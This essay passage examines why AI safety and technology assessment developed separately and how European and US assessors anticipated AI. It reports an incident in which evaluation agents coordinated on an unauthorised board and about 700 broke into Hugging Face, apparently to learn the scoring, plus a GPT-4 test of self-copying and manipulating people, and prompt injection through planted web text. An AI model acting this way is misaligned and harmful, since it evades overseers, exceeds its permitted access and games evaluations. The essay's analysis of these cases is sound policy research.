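In his next attempt, Brundage brought ideas from each side to the other. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*, with funding from the US National Science Foundation through a network for responsible innovation. Brundage wrote that Bostrom had demolished the view that people could go on ignoring the risk, and he complained that many newspaper critics had missed the point. They kept saying that present AI was limited, but Bostrom had argued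 that keeping a much more capable system safe would be hard enough to justify research now, even if such a system was decades away.

Brundage did not accept everything in Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that one AI project might pull so far ahead of the others that it could impose its goals on the world. Brundage countered with the economist Robin Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than everyone else. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had suggested that machines might run into a wall of complexity, as human intelligence perhaps does. Brundage thought the question was still open and the danger serious enough to study.

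Brundage drew his main criticism of Bostrom from his own field. Bostrom had proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to slow or how to slow them. Bostrom also wanted AI projects to cooperate, but did not explain how to get competing companies to do so. Brundage referred readers to the literature on responsible innovation, which showed how complicated such interventions are in practice. He added that AI already affected billions of people, so there was a case for governing it more democratically whether or not superintelligence arrived.

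Brundage then went to work at FHI while finishing his doctorate. He thanked Bostrom and other FHI colleagues in his thesis, and his examiners included Guston and Erik Fisher, who had tried to influence engineers by asking them questions in their laboratories. In the thesis, Brundage tried out several ways of thinking about the future of AI, two of which technology assessors already knew.

In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler ran a scenario workshop. Participants picked two major uncertainties and combined them to make four possible futures. The exercise helped them see that they had been treating separate questions about AI as one. He also surveyed AI experts and found that they disagreed about values as well as technical progress.

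The other method was formal modelling, which was closer to how FHI already worked. People had started to talk about an AI arms race, and Brundage asked which game from game theory would describe it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down needs enforcement. In a Stag Hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same, so reliable information may be enough. A government that mistakes one game for the other could spend years negotiating the wrong kind of treaty.

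The release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 gave Brundage a chance to apply these ideas. He took part in the decisions about publishing it, so his account of them is an insider's. OpenAI released smaller versions first and tried to anticipate both good and harmful uses as it went. It changed its plans because of what it expected, as advocates of responsible innovation had wanted developers to do. But less than an hour after the largest version came out that November, a public website was running it, and OpenAI could no longer take it back.

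Anticipation fitted into AI safety more easily than the other parts of responsible innovation, because people in AI safety already spent much of their time thinking about the future. Bringing other people into the decisions was harder to transfer, and Brundage said his thesis had explored it less thoroughly. He warned that unless more people had a say in shaping AI, the forecasting methods he had tested might help those who already had power to keep it.

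## Why did the two stay apart?

Researchers have measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety and technology assessment. The existing measurements are still useful because AI ethics, like technology assessment, draws on science and technology studies and tries to consult the people a technology affects. They are indirect evidence, though, since a safety researcher who never reads AI ethics research might still read the technology assessment reports written for parliaments.

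### Papers and co-authors

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first posted their mapping of the two fields in March 2026. The revised version covers 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 make up the complete proceedings of two AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they drew the other 1,780 from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

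A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper discussed the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The researchers then scored 272 of the papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 on the first score and 0.38 on the second. After reading the model's reasons, they changed some of their own scores and agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, so part of the final agreement comes from the researchers deferring to the model.

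By these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers were "disengaged" from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

The 95.4 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal but their scores can't detect one. A paper on keeping a robot stable in unfamiliar surroundings has no reason to discuss biased hiring software, but it still counts as disengaged. They also give no comparison figure, such as how often papers on computer vision discuss databases.

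One of their smaller findings, closer to technology assessment, is that methods for involving the people a system affects appeared in the ethics papers but were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. Only safety papers described what the world might be like after artificial general intelligence arrives.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them with a list of 216 keywords and a language model, in that order, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author based on their papers.

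Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Roytburg and Miller also tried to link each safety researcher to each ethics researcher through chains of co-authors, and could connect 16.9 per cent of these pairs within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

The 83.1 per cent is partly a result of the method. An author's label depends on all their papers, including joint ones, so writing a paper together makes two people look more alike. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. Also, 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two closed groups.

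Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when the field labels were shuffled. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people in computer science who write papers with a great many others.

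The two studies therefore show a real gap, though a smaller one than their headline figures suggest. Neither study explains the gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding or the mix of disciplines, though they suspect that money and politics may be the main reasons for open hostility. The two studies also could not have picked up much technology assessment, because it appears largely in books, journals and reports to parliaments.

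### The nearest thing to direct evidence

The closest look at AI risk from within technology assessment is the review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on existential risk and uncontrollable AI. They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three read each paper.

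Bareis and colleagues found very little social science in the 81 papers they reviewed. Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. We would expect this if people writing about AI risk did not read technology assessment, but the review did not count citations. It also left out preprints and forums, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and included papers on machine consciousness, which many of those researchers would not consider part of their field.

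Industry also provides a small clue. In *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019), three researchers at the software company Salesforce tried to apply responsible innovation to large AI models. They named only Miles Brundage as having already discussed the two together.

### The missing American office

The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) five years before Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. An assessment office gives a field a client and jobs, and lets people know that the field exists.

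Armin Grunwald, for example, discovered technology assessment through his local newspaper. In the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), he recalls that he had trained as a physicist and gone to work in the software industry, on things like luggage handling for a new airport. In 1990, the newspaper reported that the German parliament had opened its own assessment office. He was 30 and had never heard of technology assessment. He started looking for a job in it, and he has now run the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) for more than 25 years. In 2000, the United States had no such office for a programmer with the same worries to read about.

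But Grunwald's office in Germany is still open, as are several others in Europe. Britain's parliamentary office operated in London for all 19 years that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) existed in Oxford. ITAS, which runs Grunwald's office, did not begin its project on uncontrollable AI until 2024. If OTA's closure were the main reason for the separation, European assessors should have got to know FHI much earlier.

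The closure may still have mattered in the United States. Congress mentioned superhuman AI in its 2003 nanotechnology law, so a committee might conceivably have asked OTA about it had it still been open. No other office had OTA's standing with Congress, and American AI researchers would have found an OTA study hard to overlook.

### Who asks the question

Grunwald says in the interview that technology assessment's agenda depends strongly on those who come to it for guidance, and he distinguishes choosing a subject from studying it. In Germany, parliament chooses the subjects, and the contract with the research institute guarantees that its researchers can study them independently. The researchers could have reached their own conclusions about runaway AI, but only if parliament had first asked them to study it.

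Technology assessors waited for public demand, but AI safety's donors had the opposite incentive. Effective altruists gave extra weight to problems that few people were working on, so a danger that no parliament had asked about looked like a better use of their money. Some of the later money was also restricted to technical work. According to AlgorithmWatch, the grants OpenAI has offered since 2023 are for "technical research" on making superhuman systems safe, which largely excludes social scientists.

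The timing of the German project fits this explanation. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. The next year ITAS started its project with money from Germany's research ministry. Bareis and colleagues make clear that its researchers had not adopted AI safety's views, but politicians were now talking about the subject. ChatGPT had also come out by then and made powerful AI seem less hypothetical, so the timing alone can't show whether ChatGPT or the politicians' attention mattered more.

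Large donations can't have started the separation, because they came too late. Open Philanthropy was still spending little on technical safety research in 2015, a year after Brundage had described two fields with little contact between them. The lack of a public client goes back further, but it doesn't fully explain the assessors' lack of interest, because the Dutch Rathenau Institute could choose its own subjects. Grunwald also thinks that assessors can influence politics just by raising a question, citing a German study of power blackouts that had an effect before its results came out. An assessor worried about AI could have tried to persuade a parliament to ask for a study.

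### What people had studied

Most people in AI safety came from computer science and mathematics, with some from philosophy, while technology assessment employed many social scientists. People tend to read the literature they were trained in. Bareis and colleagues reviewed papers that measure AI mainly by engineering standards, and they suspect the reason is that the papers contain little social science. Hecker's Cambridge dissertation finds a similar gap in philosophy, where scholars of existential risk tend to sideline the problems that Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders raised about technology and human agency in the decades after the Second World War.

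Academics also stayed away from AI safety. David Krueger, the AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed work on alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Technology assessors rely on their reputation with parliaments and universities, so they had a practical reason to be careful about associating with the field.

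Individual careers don't fit this explanation so well. Grunwald moved from physics to software to philosophy, a path that would have seemed normal at FHI. Alfred Nordmann and Rebecca Roache were both philosophers and argued about speculative ethics in the same journal, but their shared training did not bring them together.

Sundaram's chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) shows that someone concerned with existential risk could use ideas from technology assessment, though it came out 18 years after FHI opened. She draws on responsible innovation and the Collingridge dilemma to argue that people worried about extinction have thought too much about laws and world government, and too little about how scientists are trained and what their colleagues expect of them.

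The two fields' separate journals and forums are at least partly a result of their separation. In 2005 there was hardly any AI safety literature for technology assessors to read. As the forums grew, their members found most of the readers and critics they wanted there and had less reason to publish elsewhere. The difference in training between the two fields then grew from a modest obstacle into a serious one.

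### The machine or its surroundings

Safety researchers usually study the AI system, while technology assessors usually study what happens around it. Bareis and colleagues complain that most of the papers they read treat AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. Among the few exceptions they found, David Thorstad argued that the growth would run into physical limits on chipmaking and diminishing returns from research. Leggett compared runaway AI with the modern economy, describing the corporate market as a machine that already manipulates people better than any person could.

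Thorstad's argument is about the conditions surrounding AI development, but it bears directly on how quickly an AI could improve itself, a central question in AI safety. Whether or not he was right about the limits, researchers who want to answer that question need to know something about chip factories. The lack of contact between the two groups is more puzzling because each had information the other could use.

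Technology assessors also study the technology itself. Grunwald divides their work into advice to politicians, public dialogue, and direct work with engineers on products. He thinks the engineering work might be the largest of the three, if one counts every engineer who assesses a product's environmental effects over its lifetime. OTA's analysts examined how a missile defence system's software might fail.

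The difference in subject matter explains why FHI's and ITAS's publications looked so different, but not why the two didn't read each other's work. In other fields, people who study different sides of the same thing often stay in touch. A structural engineer and a town planner, for example, ask different questions about a bridge but read each other's reports because the same authority commissions both. No authority was commissioning work from FHI and ITAS together.

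### Whether anyone can know

Two surveys of AI researchers show how differently the fields treat the future. Grace and others asked when AI would reach human level, and on average the experts gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2061. Several of the papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues cite this survey. The Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says it valued the answers as a guide to how these researchers see the risks today, rather than as predictions.

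Bareis and colleagues explain this second attitude. Nobody can confirm or refute a story about AI escaping control decades from now, so they think one can only judge how plausible it is. They distrust the numbers in the papers they reviewed, such as a proposed limit of 5 per cent on the chance of creating an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. They argue that such figures make guesswork look objective.

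A safety researcher could fairly reply that somebody has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and "plausible" doesn't tell them whether to spend a thousand dollars or a billion. So when the two did talk, the assessor was likely to find the safety researcher's estimates falsely precise, while the safety researcher thought the assessor was refusing to answer. This disagreement could have kept them apart even after they had met, which the other explanations don't account for as well.

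People within each field disagreed, though. In their paper *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2022) complained that their own field needed better tools for assessing risk and dealing with uncertainty. Yudkowsky himself argued that it was nearly impossible to say when general AI would arrive.

Grunwald lists early warning among the roles technology assessors have taken. Some followed the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that people facing a powerful new technology should give more weight to their fears than to their hopes. Grunwald thinks it would be a mistake to limit technology assessment to warnings. Still, a field that included followers of Jonas could also have included FHI.

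### Companies that paid for themselves

Responsible innovation works mainly through public funders, who can attach conditions to a grant. Varshney and colleagues observed in 2019 that the largest AI models came mostly from big institutions, especially companies, because universities could not afford to train them. No research council could halt such a project as one had held up the British balloon test.

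They didn't expect the companies to restrain themselves, either. AI researchers compete for the top place on public leaderboards, and people competing for a clear goal find it hard to ask whether they should pursue it. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 from publication but kept developing the technology. A student using computing power from Google soon reported that he had reproduced the model.

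Varshney and colleagues also found a gap in responsible innovation. Its scholars had focused on the people who develop a technology and ignored users who adapt it for other purposes. Rural Americans, for example, used Ford's Model T to run washing machines, saws and water pumps. Someone with a published AI model can similarly adapt it to a new task by retraining only its last few layers, which takes little computing power. A funder could not control that person even if it had complete control over the developer.

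All this explains why responsible innovation had so little influence on AI companies, but the separation began too early for this to explain its origin. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. When Brundage wrote his first appeal to AI researchers in 2013, many of them still worked in universities and depended on public grants.

An assessor also doesn't need to control research funding to start a conversation. In the Netherlands, constructive technology assessment brought Unilever into discussions with environmental groups. Sundaram's own example is amateur biology laboratories, which work outside universities. She interviewed their members and found that the laboratories had codes of ethics, screened newcomers and required people to work in groups. The comparison is too favorable to AI companies, which have far stronger commercial reasons to hurry, but it shows that a funder's conditions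 are not the only way to influence research.

### Nanotechnology and Oxford

Nanotechnology had most of the same obstacles, but differences in training and subject matter did not prevent contact between the fields once somebody paid for it. Chemists studied materials, while social scientists studied society, had different training and read different journals. The argument over speculative ethics was also largely about nanotechnology to begin with. Yet from 2005 American social scientists worked alongside nanotechnology researchers for years, because Congress had passed a law calling for it and the National Science Foundation paid for two centres.

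The money brought social scientists together with people who were making new materials, but not with Eric Drexler. Many people in responsible innovation saw his dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley as a warning against predictions about the distant future. If Congress had paid for similar centres for AI in 2005, social scientists would probably have joined university machine-learning laboratories, but they might still never have contacted FHI.

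The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the James Martin Institute were both part of the University of Oxford, so neither distance nor the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in Washington can explain why they stayed apart. They did meet at a 2006 conference. But in about a decade, their closeness led only to the well-known dispute between Nordmann and Roache, which that conference set off, and to Brundage later taking a job at FHI.

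Researchers at the two Oxford institutes had no reason to work together more closely. James Martin's money went to both, but no funder required them to collaborate, whereas the nanotechnology law had required scientists and social scientists to do so. When people from the two sides did engage, they argued about whether anyone should reason from a merely possible future.

### Which explanations matter most

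The two fields stayed apart mainly because they had no common client. When governments provided one, for nanotechnology in 2003 and for the ITAS project in 2024, technology assessors took up the work, although they were as sceptical about long-range prediction as before. The fields' disagreement about foresight mattered almost as much, because it best explains why the people who did meet achieved so little together.

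| Order | Explanation | Cause or effect of the separation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different clients and donors | A cause from the start; large donations reinforced it after 2015 | Moderate: two cases in which public money changed what assessors did |
| 2 | Opposed views of foresight | A cause, and the main reason that meetings led to little | Moderate: well documented, but among a small number of people |
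| 3 | Different disciplines and journals | A small cause at first, then increasingly an effect | Moderate for the difference, weak for its importance |
| 4 | Private money in AI | A cause only of its persistence, from the mid-2010s | Good on timing, weak on how much it mattered |
| 5 | A different object of study | Mostly an effect of training and of what clients asked | Weak |
| 6 | OTA's closure | A minor cause, in the United States only | Good, because European offices stayed open |

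OTA's closure ranks last in the table because European assessors took no early part in AI safety even though they had their own offices. The order of the first two rows is less certain because it rests on a handful of cases, and in each of them more than one thing changed at once.

An office that could choose its own subjects, such as the Rathenau Institute, would provide a better test. If its records showed that staff had considered a study of runaway AI before 2014 and rejected it as too speculative, the disagreement about foresight would be the stronger explanation. If nobody there had suggested one, the records would not show which explanation was stronger, since the staff might have been waiting for someone to ask or might never have thought the subject worth raising.

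## What did technology assessment miss about AI?

Technology assessors had little contact with AI safety, but they wrote about AI, so we can check how well they anticipated its development. Five publications from 2000 to 2023 cover robots, AI in general and language models.

The earliest is an article on intelligent robots from October 2000, in a journal of the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies, a research centre of the European Commission. The Foresight Institute filed it under "limited-vision dept." in *EC Center examines impact of robotics, AI*, a notice written for American technology enthusiasts. GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), based on a two-day forum with 21 experts. In the same week the European Parliament's assessment office, STOA, published the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a collection of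 four essays by outside authors. Two years later STOA's own analyst, Boucher (2020), surveyed the whole subject in *Artificial intelligence* and offered members more than 100 possible measures. The last is Albrecht's (2023) study of ChatGPT and similar models for the German parliament's assessment office, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*.

| Publication | What it expected of general-purpose AI | What it left out |
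|---|---|---|
| European Commission institute, 2000 | Nothing; it dealt with robots that replace workers | Machines as capable as people |
| GAO, 2018 | Some observers thought it decades away | Detailed study of any sector except cybersecurity, vehicles, criminal justice and finance |
| STOA essays, 2018 | Four conflicting views | An agreed answer |
| Boucher, 2020 | Impossible with current technology | Language models as a route to it |
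| Albrecht, 2023 | Wide abilities, with built-in limits in logic and accuracy | Loss of human control, except in a footnote |

### They had heard the argument

The European assessors knew that some people worried about general AI. In October 2017, STOA held a workshop in Brussels on whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. The panel included Miles Brundage, by then at Oxford, and Olle Häggström (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2018). According to a summary of the workshop, the computer scientist Peter Bentley argued that AI would never have the general intelligence to threaten humanity (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017). Brundage and Häggström took the risks more seriously.

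STOA's later work mostly agreed with Bentley. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) contrasted AI that helps diagnose cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects "centuries from now". He called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". In his 2020 study, he explained superintelligence and the singularity at some length but classed AI's escape from human control as a speculative challenge, along with artificial emotions. He discussed simulated evolution, quantum computers, copying a human brain and biological components as possible routes to general AI.

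The method that has come closest appears elsewhere in Boucher's study, in his explanation of phone keyboards. He called predictive text "quite simple", because it links each word to others that commonly follow it. In the same year, OpenAI let selected testers try GPT-3, which had learned from an enormous amount of writing to continue a text in a broadly similar way. It could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. Boucher reported that most experts saw fundamental limits in existing methods, so he was following informed opinion, but he gave his readers no reason to watch language models in particular.

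By 2023, Albrecht could examine GPT-3's successors. He reported the view that they only simulate understanding and the view that larger ones might gain further abilities. He doubted that making them larger was worth the money and energy. He also relayed the argument that stopping them from inventing facts would take new approaches to AI research, not just more time and effort. He listed logic and mathematics among their weaknesses.

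The weakness in mathematics did not last. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof after computer checks. Albrecht's doubts about size have held up better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) attributes most of the recent gains in ability to better algorithms, although computing power still matters a great deal.

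### What the assessors got right

Technology assessors did much better on effects that did not depend on AI becoming general. In 2000, the Commission's institute was already considering how governments might respond if intelligent machines displaced service workers as well as factory workers. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center jobs worldwide were 5.3 per cent below their December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots.

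GAO expected AI to help find and patch weaknesses in software, but AI has turned out to be much better at finding them. More than 100,000 weaknesses had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, November 2026). People had fixed 217 of the flaws on Anthropic's public list of those its AI had found, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the programmers responsible, according to a review cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). GAO was also right that AI would have far-reaching effects even if its abilities stopped improving in 2018.

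Boucher warned about biased algorithms, realistic fake videos and the concentration of AI in a few companies. Lawmakers read at least some of this work. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking for new legislation, cites an earlier STOA study near the top.

Albrecht has the best record of the five. He expected language models to affect programmers, lawyers and journalists, whose work earlier automation had hardly touched, and he foresaw more convincing phishing emails. He saw that plugins, which connect a model to other services, would let ChatGPT send emails as well as write them. He described how an attacker could plant text on a web page to manipulate a chatbot that reads it, which is still a problem for AI agents. He also wanted public money for better tests of the models.

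### Ordinary harms and the worst case

Albrecht writes little in his report about what a model might do against its makers' wishes. In a footnote, he mentions a test of whether GPT-4 could get onto the internet on its own, copy itself and manipulate people into solving captchas, the puzzles that keep programs out of websites. In another, he mentions the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training more powerful models, then cites two critics.

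The other assessors also focused on what AI would usually do. GAO reviewed benefits and challenges sector by sector, and its chief scientist, Tim Persons, said on GAO's podcast that people should be "concerned but not overly concerned". Boucher saw some value in dystopian scenarios, but mainly because they could help people prepare for "more moderate trends".

Studying a technology's harms and then correcting them works when the harm is gradual. If a hiring program is biased, researchers can collect its decisions, measure the bias and get the company to correct it. This approach works less well for AI agents, which can do serious damage on other people's computers before anyone has a set of ordinary cases to study.

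In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that grew out of the team behind the GPT-4 test, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

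The break-in was far from human extinction, but it was the kind of event that the assessors had classed as speculative, and it came six years after Boucher's study rather than centuries later. Albrecht wrote about plugins, the main ingredient, but treated them as a way of automating office work. An assessor interested in the worst case would have asked what many systems with plugins might do together while nobody was watching.

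### AlgorithmWatch's defence of the present

Some critics think assessors were right to focus on ordinary harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously but make three complaints about how AI safety's donors and philosophers reason about them.

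People who assume that superintelligence is coming stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to align it. This technological determinism fairly describes some company executives' thinking, but it fits Eliezer Yudkowsky badly. Loi and colleagues give him as a pessimistic example, yet they cite an article in which he called for shutting AI development down, so he must think that people can stop it.

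Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. A survey of AI researchers yields personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those of a coin toss, yet effective altruists let these guesses outweigh every present concern in their calculations. Loi and colleagues suspect these calculations also favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. As a counterexample, they describe a longer chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with a threat to its existence.

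AlgorithmWatch's last complaint is that a focus on extinction is not politically neutral. It seems neutral because nobody favours extinction, but it leaves out rights and dignity, which are hard to put into the calculation. AlgorithmWatch would rather assess AI's effects on fundamental rights, involve the people affected and investigate particular uses. For example, it checked whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation worked in German regional elections, and found that the safeguards failed to recognise regional candidates properly.

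The objection to false precision is strong against a donor who ranks causes by multiplying guesses. It doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, because nobody needs a probability of extinction to justify studying a break-in that has already happened. The case also counts against their claim that the risks longtermists worry about have no near-term financial consequences for companies. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

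A lawsuit is the kind of accountability AlgorithmWatch wants, and California did not have to take a view on superintelligence to bring one. But holding a company to account for what 700 agents did requires someone who can find out what they did. In this case, work on present harms and work on long-term risk were both useful for that purpose, although Loi and colleagues argue that the two are structurally at odds for as long as longtermists rely on their calculations.

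### No way to measure a model

None of the five publications reports systematic tests of an AI system by the assessors themselves. GAO's experts discussed whether the standard for AI should be to perform as well as people or to make no mistakes at all, and GAO left the question for policymakers.

Albrecht faced a more practical problem, because his office had neither the time nor an established method for testing a model. He depended on outside studies, journalists and OpenAI itself. Researchers had published examples of ChatGPT getting simple problems wrong, such as saying that ten kilograms of iron weigh more than ten kilograms of feathers. After OpenAI updated the model's mathematics, Albrecht wrote that his study could not check whether the update had worked, even though ChatGPT was free to use and his report includes a picture of it telling jokes.

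Specialised testers can now answer much harder questions. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute had models try to break into a simulated company network. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never had. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access. Even so, nobody could have learned from published literature that successive models differed so much in ability.

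Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments can learn what they most need to know from such tests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They mean "normal" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

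*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on the stages by which a technology spreads. Narayanan, in slides of the same name, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. A company turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Individuals start making simple apps with the product, and eventually people and organisations change what they do to take advantage of it. Each stage takes time, and a test of a model covers only the first, so a model may pass exams for lawyers and still be of little use to a law firm.

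If the argument that AI will spread slowly is right, the assessors' habits were not so bad. Technology assessment is best at studying how places such as hospitals or courts take up a technology, and slow diffusion would leave time for that. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, adds that the argument is no reason to hold back laws against the harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

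*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor cannot infer that AI is like earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually, since a new kind of thing could also have gradual effects at first. The reply accepts that their policies may be correct, but for the opposite reason. It argues that slowing down the work that defends against AI would be especially dangerous because AI is not normal.

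Evidence on jobs from 2026 mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is a large effect on one group, but it is far from the end of work.

The gap between a model and a useful product is closing quickly, though. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of them. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Customers may still take years to reorganise their work around such agents, so these results weaken the argument about products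 more than the argument about diffusion.

The evidence from software security is similarly mixed. Clubic also reports that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of known flaws, much the same share as before, so finding a flaw still seldom leads to an attack. But twice as many flaws are now known, so about twice as many are attacked.

The Hugging Face case is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The agents did their damage during a developer's own evaluation, before any customer had to buy, install or learn to use anything. Slow diffusion limits how fast AI changes an economy, but it doesn't protect against what a model does while its developer is still testing it. An assessor who waits for adoption starts too late to catch that kind of harm.

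### Assessment at the speed of AI

GAO worked on its assessment from January 2017 to the end of March 2018. The UK AI Security Institute first saw a model beat its small, weakly defended test network in April 2026, and by 1 December models were beating its hardest network. If GAO had started a study that April and taken as long, it would publish in the summer of 2027.

The German office showed that an assessment can be much faster. The Bundestag's research committee ordered the ChatGPT study on 10 February 2023, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. Albrecht had discussed the subject with colleagues in Karlsruhe nine days earlier, and he published his report on 21 April. The committee used it for a public hearing the following week, as TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) records.

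Because he was working quickly, Albrecht had no time to commission outside experts, as the office normally does, and relied more than usual on social media and online news. He was open about this, and described his aim as gathering knowledge and critical questions quickly rather than establishing firm scientific evidence. With a few exceptions, he stopped collecting material on 24 March, ten days after GPT-4 came out. The committee still got a useful guide to the subject while it was forming its views, and a better report a year later would have come too late for that.

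Responsible innovation has the same difficulty with speed. In April 2025 a group at Arizona State University, which had been a centre of responsible innovation work since the nanotechnology programme, examined the problem using AI 2027 as a test case. AI 2027 is a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves while the United States and China race each other.

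The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) compares the scenario with the main frameworks, including the four dimensions set out in 2013. It then looks for real-world signs of the same pressures, such as companies that had cut their ethics teams, and reviews opinions from several regions.

Responsible innovation is judged "insufficient alone" because its methods need time to consult people, openness about research, and developers willing to change course. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI abilities jump every month, companies and governments keep their breakthroughs secret, and whoever pauses expects to lose. Anticipation holds up best of responsible innovation's four dimensions, since writing such a scenario is itself a form of anticipation. But nobody in the scenario has both the time and the power to act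 on the warning.

The exercise has serious limits as evidence. OpenAI's Deep Research tool prepared the text, and Andrew Maynard, who directs the initiative, reviewed and edited it. The cover carries the usual warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the text may misdescribe the scenario. It says the scenario covers five years, with superintelligence possibly arriving by the end of the decade, but AI 2027 has it arriving around the end of 2027. No panel of experts or citizens tried to use the frameworks under pressure, as people do in a crisis exercise. The test also took the scenario's speed and secrecy as given, and those assumptions nearly determine the result. Alfred Nordmann would have wanted someone to examine the scenario's credibility first.

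The proposed remedies include limits on computing power, an international inspectorate, automatic shutdown when a model crosses set limits, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems for signs of deception. People in AI safety had been working on all of these. The demand that the public have a say in their use came from responsible innovation.

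## What did AI safety miss?

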